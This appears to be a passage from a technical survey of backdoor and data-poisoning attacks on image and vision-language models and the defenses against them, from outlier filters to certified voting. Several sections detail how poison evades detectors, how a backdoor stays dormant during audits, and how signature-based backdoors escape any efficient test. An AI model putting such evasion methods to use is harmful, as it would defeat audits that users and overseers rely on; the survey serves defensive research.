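A defender who can pick out the poisoned images can delete them and train an ordinary network on the rest. This works only if poisoned images differ from clean ones in a way the defender can measure. The usual argument for such a difference is that images just like the clean ones would hardly change what the network learns, so poison that does change it must be unusual in some way.

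### Filters that remove outliers

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five simple filters. Each one gives every training example an anomaly score, discards the highest-scoring examples in each class (5% of them, for instance), and leaves the rest for training. The filters differ only in the score:

- L2: the example's distance from the average of its class.
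- Slab: the same distance, measured only along the line between the averages of the two classes.
- Loss: how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example.
- SVD: how far the example lies outside the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data.
- k-NN: the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbor.

None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters, but nobody had designed those attacks to evade a filter. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the clean data, the test data and the defense.

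An attacker can easily evade the nearest-neighbor filter by placing the poisoned points close together, so that each has several near neighbors and gets a normal score. Class averages are harder to manipulate because they barely move when only 3% of the data is poisoned. But because they are so stable, the attacker can work out in advance which region a filter based on them will accept, then search that region for the most harmful points. In effect, the attacker solves the usual two-level problem with the added constraint that every poisoned point must score below the filter's threshold.

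Solving this exactly is intractable, so Koh and colleagues developed three approximations. One starts by choosing "decoy" parameters that fit the training data well but do badly on the test data. It then looks for poisoned points that would lead training to those parameters and have a low loss under them, so the loss filter does not flag the points either.

With the filters in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on a dataset of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on movie reviews. A group of poisoned examples can therefore do serious damage even when each one passes the filter, so the reason for expecting them to be outliers is unsound. These were availability attacks on text, and they assumed an attacker who knew more than most real attackers would. A person reading the poisoned examples might still have found them odd. The results also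 don't show how well the same filters would work on images.

### Filters in latent space

Photographs vary so much in their raw pixels that a small trigger gets lost. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poison in the latent representations of a network that had already learned the backdoor. Their filter, Spectral Signatures, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
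2. For each class, compute the latent representation φ(xᵢ) of every image, and subtract the class average m.
3. Find the direction v along which the resulting vectors vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((φ(xᵢ) − m) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class, and train a new network from scratch on the rest. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender considers possible.

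The trigger is a strong sign of the target label, so training should amplify the network's response to it. That response moves the poisoned images away from the clean ones in latent space. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate the groups if

‖difference between the two group averages‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

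For the guarantee to hold, the averages have to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the class is poisoned and more than 24σ apart when 1% is, so an attacker who uses less poison makes the condition harder to meet. The filter may still work when the condition fails, since the constants in the proof are loose.

On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. The filter removed many of the poisoned images, often all of them. After retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same calculation on raw pixels didn't find the poisoned images.

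Two later filters detect the same separation in other ways. Activation Clustering splits each class into two clusters in latent space and removes the smaller one if it contains less than 35% of the class. SPECTRE estimates the average and spread of the clean images using statistics that a few outliers can't distort much, then rescales the space so that clean images vary about equally in every direction and outliers stand out. It removes images only from the class that looks most suspicious, so it discards far fewer clean images than Spectral Signatures.

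*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on a clean-label attack that put 100 poisoned images in a class of about 800. The experimenters ran the filter on only that class, and it flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 was poisoned, although picking 135 images at random would have found about 15 of the 100. In the best case, the filter found almost half of the poisoned images.

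### Poison that mixes with the clean images

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the separation between poisoned and clean images in the network's latent space, using only poisoned data. They reasoned that the separation arises because the network learns a response to the trigger strong enough to override everything else in the picture, and because it learns the trigger as a separate rule that ignores the object.

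The attack adds the trigger to images from all classes but gives the target label to only some of them, leaving the rest correctly labeled. The trigger alone then no longer predicts the label, so the network has to combine it with other details of each image. This also weakens the backdoor, so the attacker uses faint, varied triggers in the training set and the full trigger at test time.

The attack has two versions, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. Adaptive-Blend cuts a faint overlay into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each of 300 training images, 150 mislabeled and 150 correctly labeled. Adaptive-Patch adds one of four semi-transparent patches to each of 450 training images, 150 mislabeled and 300 correctly labeled. At test time, it puts two solid patches on the image.

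The table shows results on CIFAR-10. Each attack uses 150 mislabeled images, except the label-consistent attack, which uses 150 poisoned images with correct labels.

| Attack | Success, no filter | Poison removed by Spectral Signatures | Poison removed by Activation Clustering | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
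| Blended | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Sample-specific | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Label-consistent | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Source-specific | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

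SPECTRE stopped all six standard attacks but neither adaptive one. Spectral Signatures found 10% to 13% of the adaptive poison, only two or three times what removing the same number of images at random would have found. The adaptive attacks alter more images in total, but this doesn't explain why they evade detection. When Qi and colleagues doubled the poison in the other standard attacks to 300 images, the number the source-specific attack already used, SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of it. It also removed all of the source-specific attack's mislabeled images.

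Both parts of the method are necessary. Without the correctly labeled images, SPECTRE removed 67% of Adaptive-Blend's poison, and the attack's success after retraining fell to 9%. Without the weak, varied triggers, the backdoor worked only 52% of the time even before filtering. Using less poison isn't enough to evade SPECTRE, which removed 84% of the poison in a standard blended attack that used only 50 poisoned images.

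These attacks can still be detected under some conditions. They became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabeled images, because a pattern that appears so often produces a strong response despite the correctly labeled images. Even with 150, a linear classifier trained on labels marking which images were poisoned could partly separate them from the clean ones, though much less than for the standard attacks. A better filter might therefore detect this poison. On VGG-16, a network of another design, Spectral Signatures already removed more than half of it.

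SPECTRE's near-perfect results against standard attacks also don't hold on every dataset. On a dataset of German traffic signs, SPECTRE removed all the poison from BadNets but none from three other standard attacks. Spectral Signatures removed 74% of Adaptive-Patch's poison on that dataset, but also discarded a quarter of the clean images.

### Poison that the network learns early

Other defenses use the order in which a network learns. Poisoned images share a trigger, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. The gradients of clean images vary more and partly cancel, so the network should learn the backdoor before most of the real task.

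Anti-Backdoor Learning (2021) isolates the 1% of training images with the lowest loss early in training, then trains the network to unlearn them. Koh and colleagues' loss filter does the reverse and discards the images with the highest loss. Anti-Backdoor Learning depends heavily on there being many poisoned images. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it cut the success rate of BadNets from 99.9% to 3.0%. Qi and colleagues found that when only 150 images were poisoned, about 21 of the 500 images it isolated (4.2%) were poisoned. Against both adaptive attacks, it isolated no poisoned images.

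Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the first of these results in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. They also found that Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced the network's accuracy from 91.2% to 70.4% when the training data was clean.

Their own defense adds a small side branch that runs from the image straight to the final classifier, bypassing the main network, instead of sorting the images. The side branch and the main network train together, with extra loss terms that push their representations and predictions apart. The side branch is shallow and learns the trigger first, and the extra terms discourage the main network from learning it later. After training, the defender deletes the side branch, which removes most of the backdoor.

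Gradient measurements from early in training support this account. The gradients in the two branches were about equal at first. Within a few passes over the data, poisoned images produced gradients in the side branch more than 20 times as large as in the other branch for BadNets, and more than 1,000 times as large for some clean-label attacks. For clean images, the ratio stayed close to one.

The defense reduced the success rates of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 to around 1% or less and lowered accuracy on clean data by less than one percentage point. Zhu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks. One made the poison slower to learn, another kept the side branch from learning it, and the third made poisoned images resemble clean ones in latent space. These attacks succeeded between 81% and 100% of the time without the defense, and at most 1.9% of the time with it.

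This is better evidence than most defenses have, but the adaptive attacks may have been weak. The attacker optimized the triggers on a surrogate model trained for only ten passes over the data, and they transferred poorly to a network trained from scratch. The tests didn't include Qi and colleagues' attacks, which need no surrogate, and most tests used 10% poison, or 5,000 images rather than 150.

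A more practical worry is that the defense depends on the size of the side branch. With the standard two blocks of layers, WaNet and the Dynamic attack succeeded about 1% of the time. With one block or three, WaNet succeeded at least 80% of the time and Dynamic at least 65%. Both attacks include images that carry a trigger but keep their correct labels, much as Qi and colleagues' attacks do. The paper suggests adjusting the branch for new attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure which size works.

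### A trigger is also a feature

These failures might only mean that nobody has found the right measurement yet. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that there is no measurement that works in general. Their argument has four steps:

1. A feature is any property that an image either has or lacks, such as containing cat ears. "Contains the trigger" is also a property of this kind, so a trigger is a feature.
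2. Methods for removing corrupted data from a sample get their guarantees from knowing roughly how clean data is distributed, for example that it follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images.
3. Without one, nothing in the dataset marks some features as legitimate and others as planted.
4. Any method of detecting backdoors therefore has to assume something about the clean data or about the attack.

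Two examples support the third step. In one, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained network then tended to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in other pictures. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, so it isn't clear why a filter should reject it. In the other example, adding a tennis ball to a picture makes a network trained on unmodified ImageNet more likely to predict "tennis ball", so an attacker can use the ball like a planted trigger.

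Such natural backdoors are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports finding 315 triggers that nobody had planted in 56 downloaded models, most of them for images. Every model had at least one. One ImageNet network assigned 94% of the validation images to a single class when a patch covered 0.9% of the picture. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315. The paper attributes these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data. Filters that delete poisoned images cannot remove these backdoors, because the training data contains no poisoned images.

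The argument seems sound, but it relies on examples and on gaps in what is known about images, so it doesn't prove that detection is impossible. It also covers only defenders who have nothing but the dataset, and leaves out those who know where each image came from. A filter can also work very well when its assumption holds, as SPECTRE did on six attacks.

The argument is useful in practice because it shows what each defense assumes and which attack violates that assumption. Latent-space filters assume that poisoned and clean images are separated in latent space, and Qi and colleagues' attacks reduce that separation. Some other defenses assume that the trigger is small, which is false when the trigger is a hat. Others assume that learning the poisoned images doesn't help the network with clean ones, and correctly labeled poison can break that assumption.

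### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that they think an attacker can't easily violate, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average margin on images with some feature (its score for the given label minus its highest score for any other) when exactly k training images have that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more such image:

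s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A backdoor succeeds only if g is low with no poison and high with all of it, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature is even stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to worry about the planted one first.

To estimate these strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the poisoned dataset. For every image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's margin on that image from which images the network was trained on. They then searched for groups of images that strongly raise one another's margins, as images sharing a trigger should. The defense removes the 10% of images that appear most often in these groups.

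The researchers tested eight combinations of trigger, labeling and poison rate on CIFAR-10, and the assumption held in seven. In the eighth, 5% of the images were poisoned, and a random half of the data still contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem, but the researchers could detect it only because they knew which images were poisoned.

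With no defense, the networks correctly classified 11% to 76% of triggered images. After filtering and retraining, they classified 83% to 85% correctly, almost the same as for clean images. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, partly because most of the discarded images were clean.

An older method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better in six of the eight settings. But in the hardest setting, where 10% of the images were poisoned with correct labels, it reached only 71%, compared with 85% for the new method. SPECTRE did poorly throughout. Against one attack with false labels and 1.5% poison, it left accuracy on triggered images at 20.2%, compared with 19.9% without a defense. This poor performance is hard to reconcile with SPECTRE's results in Qi and colleagues' tests, although those tests used different triggers, networks and amounts of poison.

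Nobody tested the strongest-feature method on Qi and colleagues' attacks, which look difficult for it. In these attacks, some images with the trigger have the target label and others have their correct labels. Adding another image with the trigger can push the network either way, so the trigger's average strength may be low. In a clean dataset, the strongest feature is natural, so the method would presumably discard useful images that contain it. Most defenders also could not train the method's 100,000 networks on a dataset much larger than CIFAR-10.

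### Starting from verified examples

Another response to the argument is to give the filter information from outside the dataset. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an expert has correctly identified a few training images as clean or poisoned. The main tests used 22 such images, of which 20 were clean (two from each CIFAR-10 class) and two were poisoned.

This is far too few to train a classifier on, so SAGE compares images instead. It uses a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, to place similar images close together in latent space. For a candidate image i, it then takes a weighted vote of the verified images j:

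estimated chance of poison = Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

Here sim(i, j) is the cosine of the angle between the representations of images i and j, and gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ determines how much more the closest images count in the vote. SAGE removes any candidate that scores at least 0.5.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE against feature collision, gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope, which is related to feature collision and surrounds the target with poisoned images in latent space. Each attack used 500 poisoned images. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and removed less than 2% of the dataset. Without a defense, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials and gradient matching in 75% to 100%. With SAGE, no attack succeeded in more than 5% of trials.

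In the gradient-matching tests, accuracy was about five points lower than without a defense. Removing so few images seems unlikely to explain the drop. Accuracy fell just as much with a rival filter that removed only about 200 images, so the difference may come from how the researchers trained the networks.

SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, each with 1% of the dataset poisoned. It reduced the success rate of *Narcissus* from 91% to 13%, and that of the other three, which choose the images to poison more carefully, from 90–94% to 27–46%. Activation Clustering reduced *Narcissus* to 4% but left the other three at 89% or more. One newer filter held all four to about 10% or less, but it discarded so much data that accuracy fell to around 50%.

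SAGE's main assumption is that somebody has already found two poisoned images. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, an inspector who picks images at random has to examine about 200 to come across two, and has to recognize them. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images with correct labels and altered features. SAGE therefore seems best suited to cleaning up after a known attack, when investigators already have some of the attacker's images.

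SAGE's results also depend on which clean images the expert verifies. It wrongly removed about 200 clean images when the verified images were spread evenly over the classes, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they were selected at random.

SAGE also assumes that the remaining poison resembles the poison already found. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, as Qi and colleagues did with their triggers, though each image would then have less effect. Han and colleagues describe this possibility but haven't tested it. They also haven't measured what happens if the expert mistakes a poisoned image for a clean one.

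## Inspecting and repairing a trained model

A defender who has a trained model but can't search its training images for poison can test the model for a backdoor, change its parameters to try to remove one, or check each input image before trusting the model's answer. Most of these methods need a small set of trusted clean images, and each assumes that a backdoor differs in a particular way from everything else the network has learned.

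### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, assumes that a backdoor needs an unusually small trigger. To make a clean network label every picture "truck", an attacker normally has to change much of each picture. If the network has a backdoor, changing the few pixels of the trigger is enough. The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class, so the method searches for a patch for each class t in turn:

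min over m and p of the average of L(θ, (1 − m)·x + m·p, t) + λ·‖m‖₁

Here x runs over the trusted clean images and p is a pattern. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the pattern replaces the image at that pixel. The sum of those values, ‖m‖₁, is roughly the patch's area, and λ sets how strongly the search favors small patches.

The method then looks for a class whose patch is much smaller than the others:

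anomaly index = |patch size − median size| / (1.48 · MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median. Suppose the median patch covers 80 pixels, the MAD is 10 pixels, and the patch for "truck" covers 10 pixels. Its index is 70/(1.48 × 10), or about 4.7. Neural Cleanse treats an unusually small patch with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. The defender can then paste the patch onto clean images, keep their correct labels, and retrain the network to ignore it.

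Trigger reconstruction searches for one patch that works on images from every class. Overlays and warps that cover the whole picture violate this assumption, as do source-specific triggers, which work only on images from certain classes. An attacker who can only poison data may still find the method hard to evade, since Nguyen and Tran's warping attack escaped it only when they also controlled training.

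*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who supplies the model and fully controls its training. The victim freezes the downloaded network (the "backbone") and adapts it to a new task by learning a border of pixels, called a visual prompt, to add to every picture. The attacker alternates between learning such a border, as the victim would, and training the network to misclassify pictures that have both a border and a white square. With a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 98.7% of the time.

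Neural Cleanse gave all six backdoored CIFAR-10 models an index between 1.03 and 1.45, so it classified them as clean. ABS, which stimulates individual neurons and tries to reconstruct a trigger from suspicious ones, also classified all six as clean. A third detector, MNTD, consists of 50 classifiers trained on examples of clean and backdoored networks. At least 98% of these classifiers flagged the two models built on a network called BiT, but only between 2% and 40% flagged the other four.

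Three of the six backdoors had no single target class, so Neural Cleanse was very unlikely to find them. Its failure on the other three is more surprising, since the white square covered only 0.2% of the picture. Yang and colleagues ran the detectors on models with a prompt attached, so their explanation for the attack's stealth, that the backdoor stays dormant until a prompt is present, doesn't account for these results.

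### A backdoor that is off during the audit

In *Capacity Overflow*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that depends on how many pictures the model processes at once. The attacker controls the training, the weights and the recommended settings for running the model.

The attack targets mixture-of-experts networks, in which some layers consist of parallel subnetworks called experts. The network cuts each picture into small pieces, called tokens, and sends each token to only a few experts. Each expert has a limited capacity per batch:

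C = c · N/E

N is the number of tokens in the batch, E is the number of experts, and c is an adjustable capacity factor. Tokens beyond the limit skip the layer.

The attacker trains an early layer to respond to the trigger and a deeper layer to cancel that response. The cancellation works only if the deeper layer processes nearly all its tokens, so the attacker also supplies settings that drop more tokens in large batches, starting with the most informative. The trigger worked at most 8.9% of the time in batches of up to 32 pictures, and 76% to 87% of the time in batches of 128.

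Zou and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and three other standard defenses on batches of 32 at full capacity, and count all four as evaded. On two traffic-sign models, Neural Cleanse reported an index above 2, but for the wrong class. A cautious buyer might have rejected those models anyway. The tests don't show whether the detectors would have found the backdoor while it was active.

Zou and colleagues advise auditors to test a range of batch sizes and capacity settings. Keeping the capacity setting c at its normal value of 1.05 may be an even simpler precaution. Capacity grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a large batch doesn't overload the experts by itself, and the attack depends on the supplied settings. With c at 1.05, the trigger worked less than 5% of the time in batches of 64.

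### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A wider audit could expose that attack, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures to prove that such an audit cannot expose some backdoors. A digital signature is a code for a message that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key.

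A malicious trainer can add a signature check to a model. The model treats some fine details of the input as a signature on the rest, and returns the attacker's answer if the signature is valid. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the clean model. An auditor who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, and cryptographers believe such forgery is infeasible.

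Someone who can read the network's parameters might notice the signature check. But the researchers also constructed a backdoor for certain algorithms that learn from randomly chosen features. It stays hidden even from an auditor who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof that the backdoor stays hidden relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

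Both constructions require control of training. Someone who only contributes images can't add a signature check to the model or choose the trainer's random numbers. The result therefore rules out a general test for models from an untrusted supplier, but it leaves open whether defenders can detect backdoors planted through data alone.

If no test is fully reliable, a defender can try to repair every downloaded model, whether or not it looks suspicious. The program described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* later shifted from detection toward repair and began to stress the need for redundant defenses.

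### Pruning and retraining

Fine-Pruning, from 2018, assumes that a backdoor sits in neurons that are idle on clean images. The defender runs the trusted clean set through the network, removes the neurons that respond least, and fine-tunes the rest on clean images to recover accuracy. An attacker can violate this assumption by making the backdoor share neurons with the normal task, so that pruning damages both.

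Pruning can fail even when the backdoor is in dormant neurons. In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. In one version, the attacker edits the weights to store the backdoor in dormant neurons, which hold about 1.8% of the adjustable parameters. Pruning should work unusually well in this case, but it lowered the attack's success rate only from 94.5% to 73.4%, perhaps because it removed too few of the neurons that held the backdoor.

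Plain fine-tuning assumes that enough training on clean data overwrites the backdoor. Clean images lack the trigger, though, so they may do little to weaken the network's response to it. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) tries to get more out of the same data:

1. The defender copies the backdoored network and fine-tunes the copy on clean images. This copy is the teacher.
2. The defender then trains the original network on clean images to give correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in a picture each layer responds most strongly.

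NAD works only if fine-tuning has already weakened the backdoor in the teacher, so an attack that survives fine-tuning may survive NAD as well.

Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Follow My Eyes*, tested these repairs against an attacker who needs to control only a small share of the training data. The victim's model predicts scanpaths, the sequences of points that people look at when searching a scene for something such as a fork. One backdoor redirects the predicted search to a knife, and another adds extra stops so that the search takes longer. The attacker poisoned 10% of 21,622 training examples, and the defender had 1,081 clean ones. These are the results when the trigger was a white patch:

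| Repair | Misdirection: attack success | Misdirection: targets found on clean inputs | Delay: attack success | Delay: similarity to human scanpaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.2% | 77.6% | 70.1% | 0.427 |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.4% | 67.3% | 6.1% | 0.269 |
| NAD | 40.9% | 81.2% | 22.4% | 0.441 |

For the delay attack, the researchers considered a similarity of at least 0.403 usable. Even a clean model has a "success rate" of about 5% on this attack. Fine-Pruning nearly eliminated both attacks but left the model's similarity far below that threshold. NAD cut the delay attack's success rate by about three quarters without lowering similarity. When the trigger was an invisible character in the written query instead of a patch, the success rate after NAD was still 82.4%.

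None of the five defenses that Romero and colleagues tried both removed an attack and kept the model usable, though for misdirection "usable" is a matter of judgment. After Fine-Pruning, the model found 67% of its targets, compared with 87% for a model trained without poison, which might be acceptable for some applications.

Yang and colleagues may also have judged one repair, a pruning method called CLP, too harshly. CLP removes parts of the network that are overly sensitive to changes in the input, and it doesn't need a clean set. It stopped the attack on ResNet18, while their backdoor on ResNet50 still worked 99.1% of the time after NAD. The researchers counted CLP as a failure because accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.5% to 52.1%. But an unpoisoned ResNet18 adapted in the same way scored only 54.1%. The backdoored model had been more accurate because the attacker had trained it on CIFAR-10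 images, so the repair left the victim with a model only 2 points less accurate than an honest supplier's.

### Whether the backdoor is really gone

A repaired network may still contain a backdoor even if its attack success rate is low. Min and colleagues tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They took models that standard repairs had apparently cleaned, then trained them for five more passes over a small dataset that included a few poisoned images. A clean network can't learn a backdoor from so few poisoned images, so if attack success rises again quickly, traces of the old backdoor must have remained.

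The backdoors did return, and the researchers call the safety of such repairs superficial. To exploit this weakness, an attacker would need another chance to poison the model, which is realistic if its operators keep fine-tuning it on new pictures. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without retraining, by adding a specially designed perturbation to triggered pictures. This worked much better on repaired models than on clean ones, which is further evidence that the repairs leave traces of the backdoor.

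Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model. Ideally, as *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains, the result is equivalent to a model retrained from scratch without those examples. Researchers developed unlearning largely for privacy, where the person asking for deletion can identify all the data to be removed. A defender against poisoning may have identified only some of the poisoned examples, and someone who downloads a finished model often has none of them.

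*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) addresses the case where a defender knows only part of the poison. Full retraining, normally the standard that unlearning methods try to match, can fail here because the unidentified poison stays in the dataset and plants the backdoor again. *Potion* adjusts the trained model instead. This reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on.

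Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) reported much less encouraging results in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They tested practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, and the harm persisted even when the methods could use a fairly large amount of computation. Some of their attacks needed no trigger, whereas Schoepf and Foster concentrated on triggers, which may explain part of the disagreement. Unlearning is therefore hard to rely on as a general repair for poisoned models.

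### Checking each picture at run time

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and look for triggers in incoming pictures. STRIP, from 2019, assumes that a trigger overrides everything else in a picture. It blends each incoming picture with several trusted clean ones, and measures how much the network's answers vary using their average entropy:

H = −(1/n) Σ Σ p · log₂ p

The sums run over the n blended pictures and over the classes, and p is the probability the network gives each class. If every blend gets the same label with near certainty, H is close to 0. If the network spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, H is about 3.3. STRIP flags pictures with unusually low entropy, and the defender sets the threshold using clean images.

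The premise does not hold for triggers that don't survive blending, or for backdoors whose output depends on the rest of the picture. One example of the latter is the hidden questions in *Phantasia*, which a similar overlay test sometimes missed.

The data-only version of the robot attack in *ATAAT* poisoned 5% of the training examples, or one to three demonstrations per task, and succeeded 83.5% of the time. It still succeeded 76.2% of the time against a simplified version of STRIP, which measures how much the robot's actions vary, and 27.1% of the time against a simplified clustering check on latent representations.

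Both checks also raised many false alarms, because a robot's normal movements vary widely. The paper's text gives false alarm rates of 18.4% for STRIP and 62.5% for clustering, but its table swaps them. If the table is right, clustering stops most attacks and wrongly flags about one normal input in five, while STRIP is practically useless. If the text is right, neither check is worth much. Even the lower rate would be a serious problem for a robot that has to work continuously.

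### Two defenses that faced adaptive attacks

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* proposes CleanSight, a defense that examines the model's internal attention rather than the input image. A vision-language model divides its attention between image tokens and the words of the user's question. The researchers found that a trigger draws attention away from the words and toward the part of the image that contains the trigger.

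CleanSight computes the ratio of image attention to text attention in several middle layers. It compares these ratios with their averages on 200 clean examples and flags the input if they differ too much. It then makes the later layers ignore the image tokens that received unusual attention. The attacker in this study controls the whole fine-tuning process but can change only the parts of the model meant for fine-tuning, because the defender can compare the rest with the official release.

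CleanSight kept the success rate of all six attacks below 5% on four datasets, with little loss of quality on clean inputs in most tests. The hardest attack was TrojVLM, which keeps most of the model's normal answer and so shifts attention less.

The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of CleanSight. They added penalties to the backdoor's training that kept the attention ratio low, kept CleanSight's anomaly score within the normal range, or spread attention evenly over the image. With three kinds of trigger, these attacks succeeded between 0% and 7.4% of the time. CleanSight still flagged at least 92% of the triggered inputs, even when the penalty directly targeted its score.

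This is good evidence that a backdoor of this kind is hard to separate from its effect on attention. But each penalty targeted either the detection or the removal of suspicious tokens, and no attack combined the two kinds of penalty. The adaptive tests also left out TrojVLM, the attack that had come closest to working. A penalty that left over 92% of inputs flagged may have been too weak, so a better-optimized attack could do more damage.

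*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) protects image encoders whose latent representations other systems use. The defender needs only public images and public models, not clean images from the encoder's own training data. DEFUSE assumes that a trigger makes the encoder's representation of an image disagree with the image's visible content. It trains a generator to produce an image from that representation, then uses a separate trusted encoder to compare the generated image with the original. If a triggered photograph of a dog produces an image of a banana, the similarity is low and DEFUSE flags the photograph.

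The researchers tested DEFUSE against four attacks that only poison data and three that control training. It found between 76% and 98% of the triggered images, and 77% to 92% of the images it flagged were triggered. But when only 1% of a dataset was poisoned and the defender could discard at most 10% of the data, DEFUSE filtered effectively only against Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP.

In the adaptive test, the attacker perturbed triggered pictures by up to 16/255 to make the drawing resemble the original, which lowered DEFUSE's AUROC to 0.78. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Adding random noise to the pictures before detection raised the AUROC to 0.90. The paper illustrates this test with only 50 images and reports no attack designed to withstand the added noise.

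DEFUSE did better when the attacker poisoned the images used to train its generator. Up to 30,000 malicious images, about 3.3% of that training set, had little effect on detection. DEFUSE is less useful for repairing images than for flagging them. When the researchers replaced triggered images with the generator's versions, the two attacks they tested succeeded no more than 8% of the time. But the encoders classified only 22% and 28% of the replacements correctly, compared with 60% to 63% of clean images.

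## Certified limits on what poisoning can do

A certificate against poisoning relies only on a limit to how much the attacker changed, whereas filters, detectors and repairs rely on some telltale property of the poison. For a given test image x and training set D, it guarantees that a particular training method would produce the same answer for x from D and from any D′ that differs from D by at most r changes. The guarantee covers every attack within r, including those not yet invented.

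Researchers usually count the insertions and deletions needed to turn D into D′. Altering an image or its label counts as two changes, because it deletes the old version and inserts a new one.

The defender can compute a certificate without the clean data. If the attacker made at most r changes, the clean set is within r changes of the poisoned set. A certificate computed on the poisoned set therefore guarantees that training on the clean set would have given the same answer.

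### A vote among separately trained networks

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, derive such a guarantee from a vote:

1. A hash function turns each training image into a whole number, in their case the sum of its pixel values. The remainder after division by k decides which of k parts the image joins.
2. The defender trains one network on each part.
3. Each network labels the test image, and the most common label wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

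The hash must depend only on the image itself. If the defender assigned images to parts in rotation, inserting one image would move every later image to a different part. Training must also be repeatable, so the defender sorts the images in each part and fixes the random seeds.

An inserted or deleted image then changes only one part, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer can't change as long as

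r ≤ (n₁ − n₂) / 2

If the runner-up would win a tie, the defender first subtracts one from the gap.

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images and k is 250, so each network learns from about 200 images. For one test picture, 150 networks vote "airplane", 60 vote "bird" and the remaining 40 are split among other classes. The gap is 90, so the certificate covers 45 insertions or deletions, or 44 if "bird" would win a tie. It covers only 22 altered images, because each alteration counts as a deletion and an insertion. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash function, the network design and the seeds.

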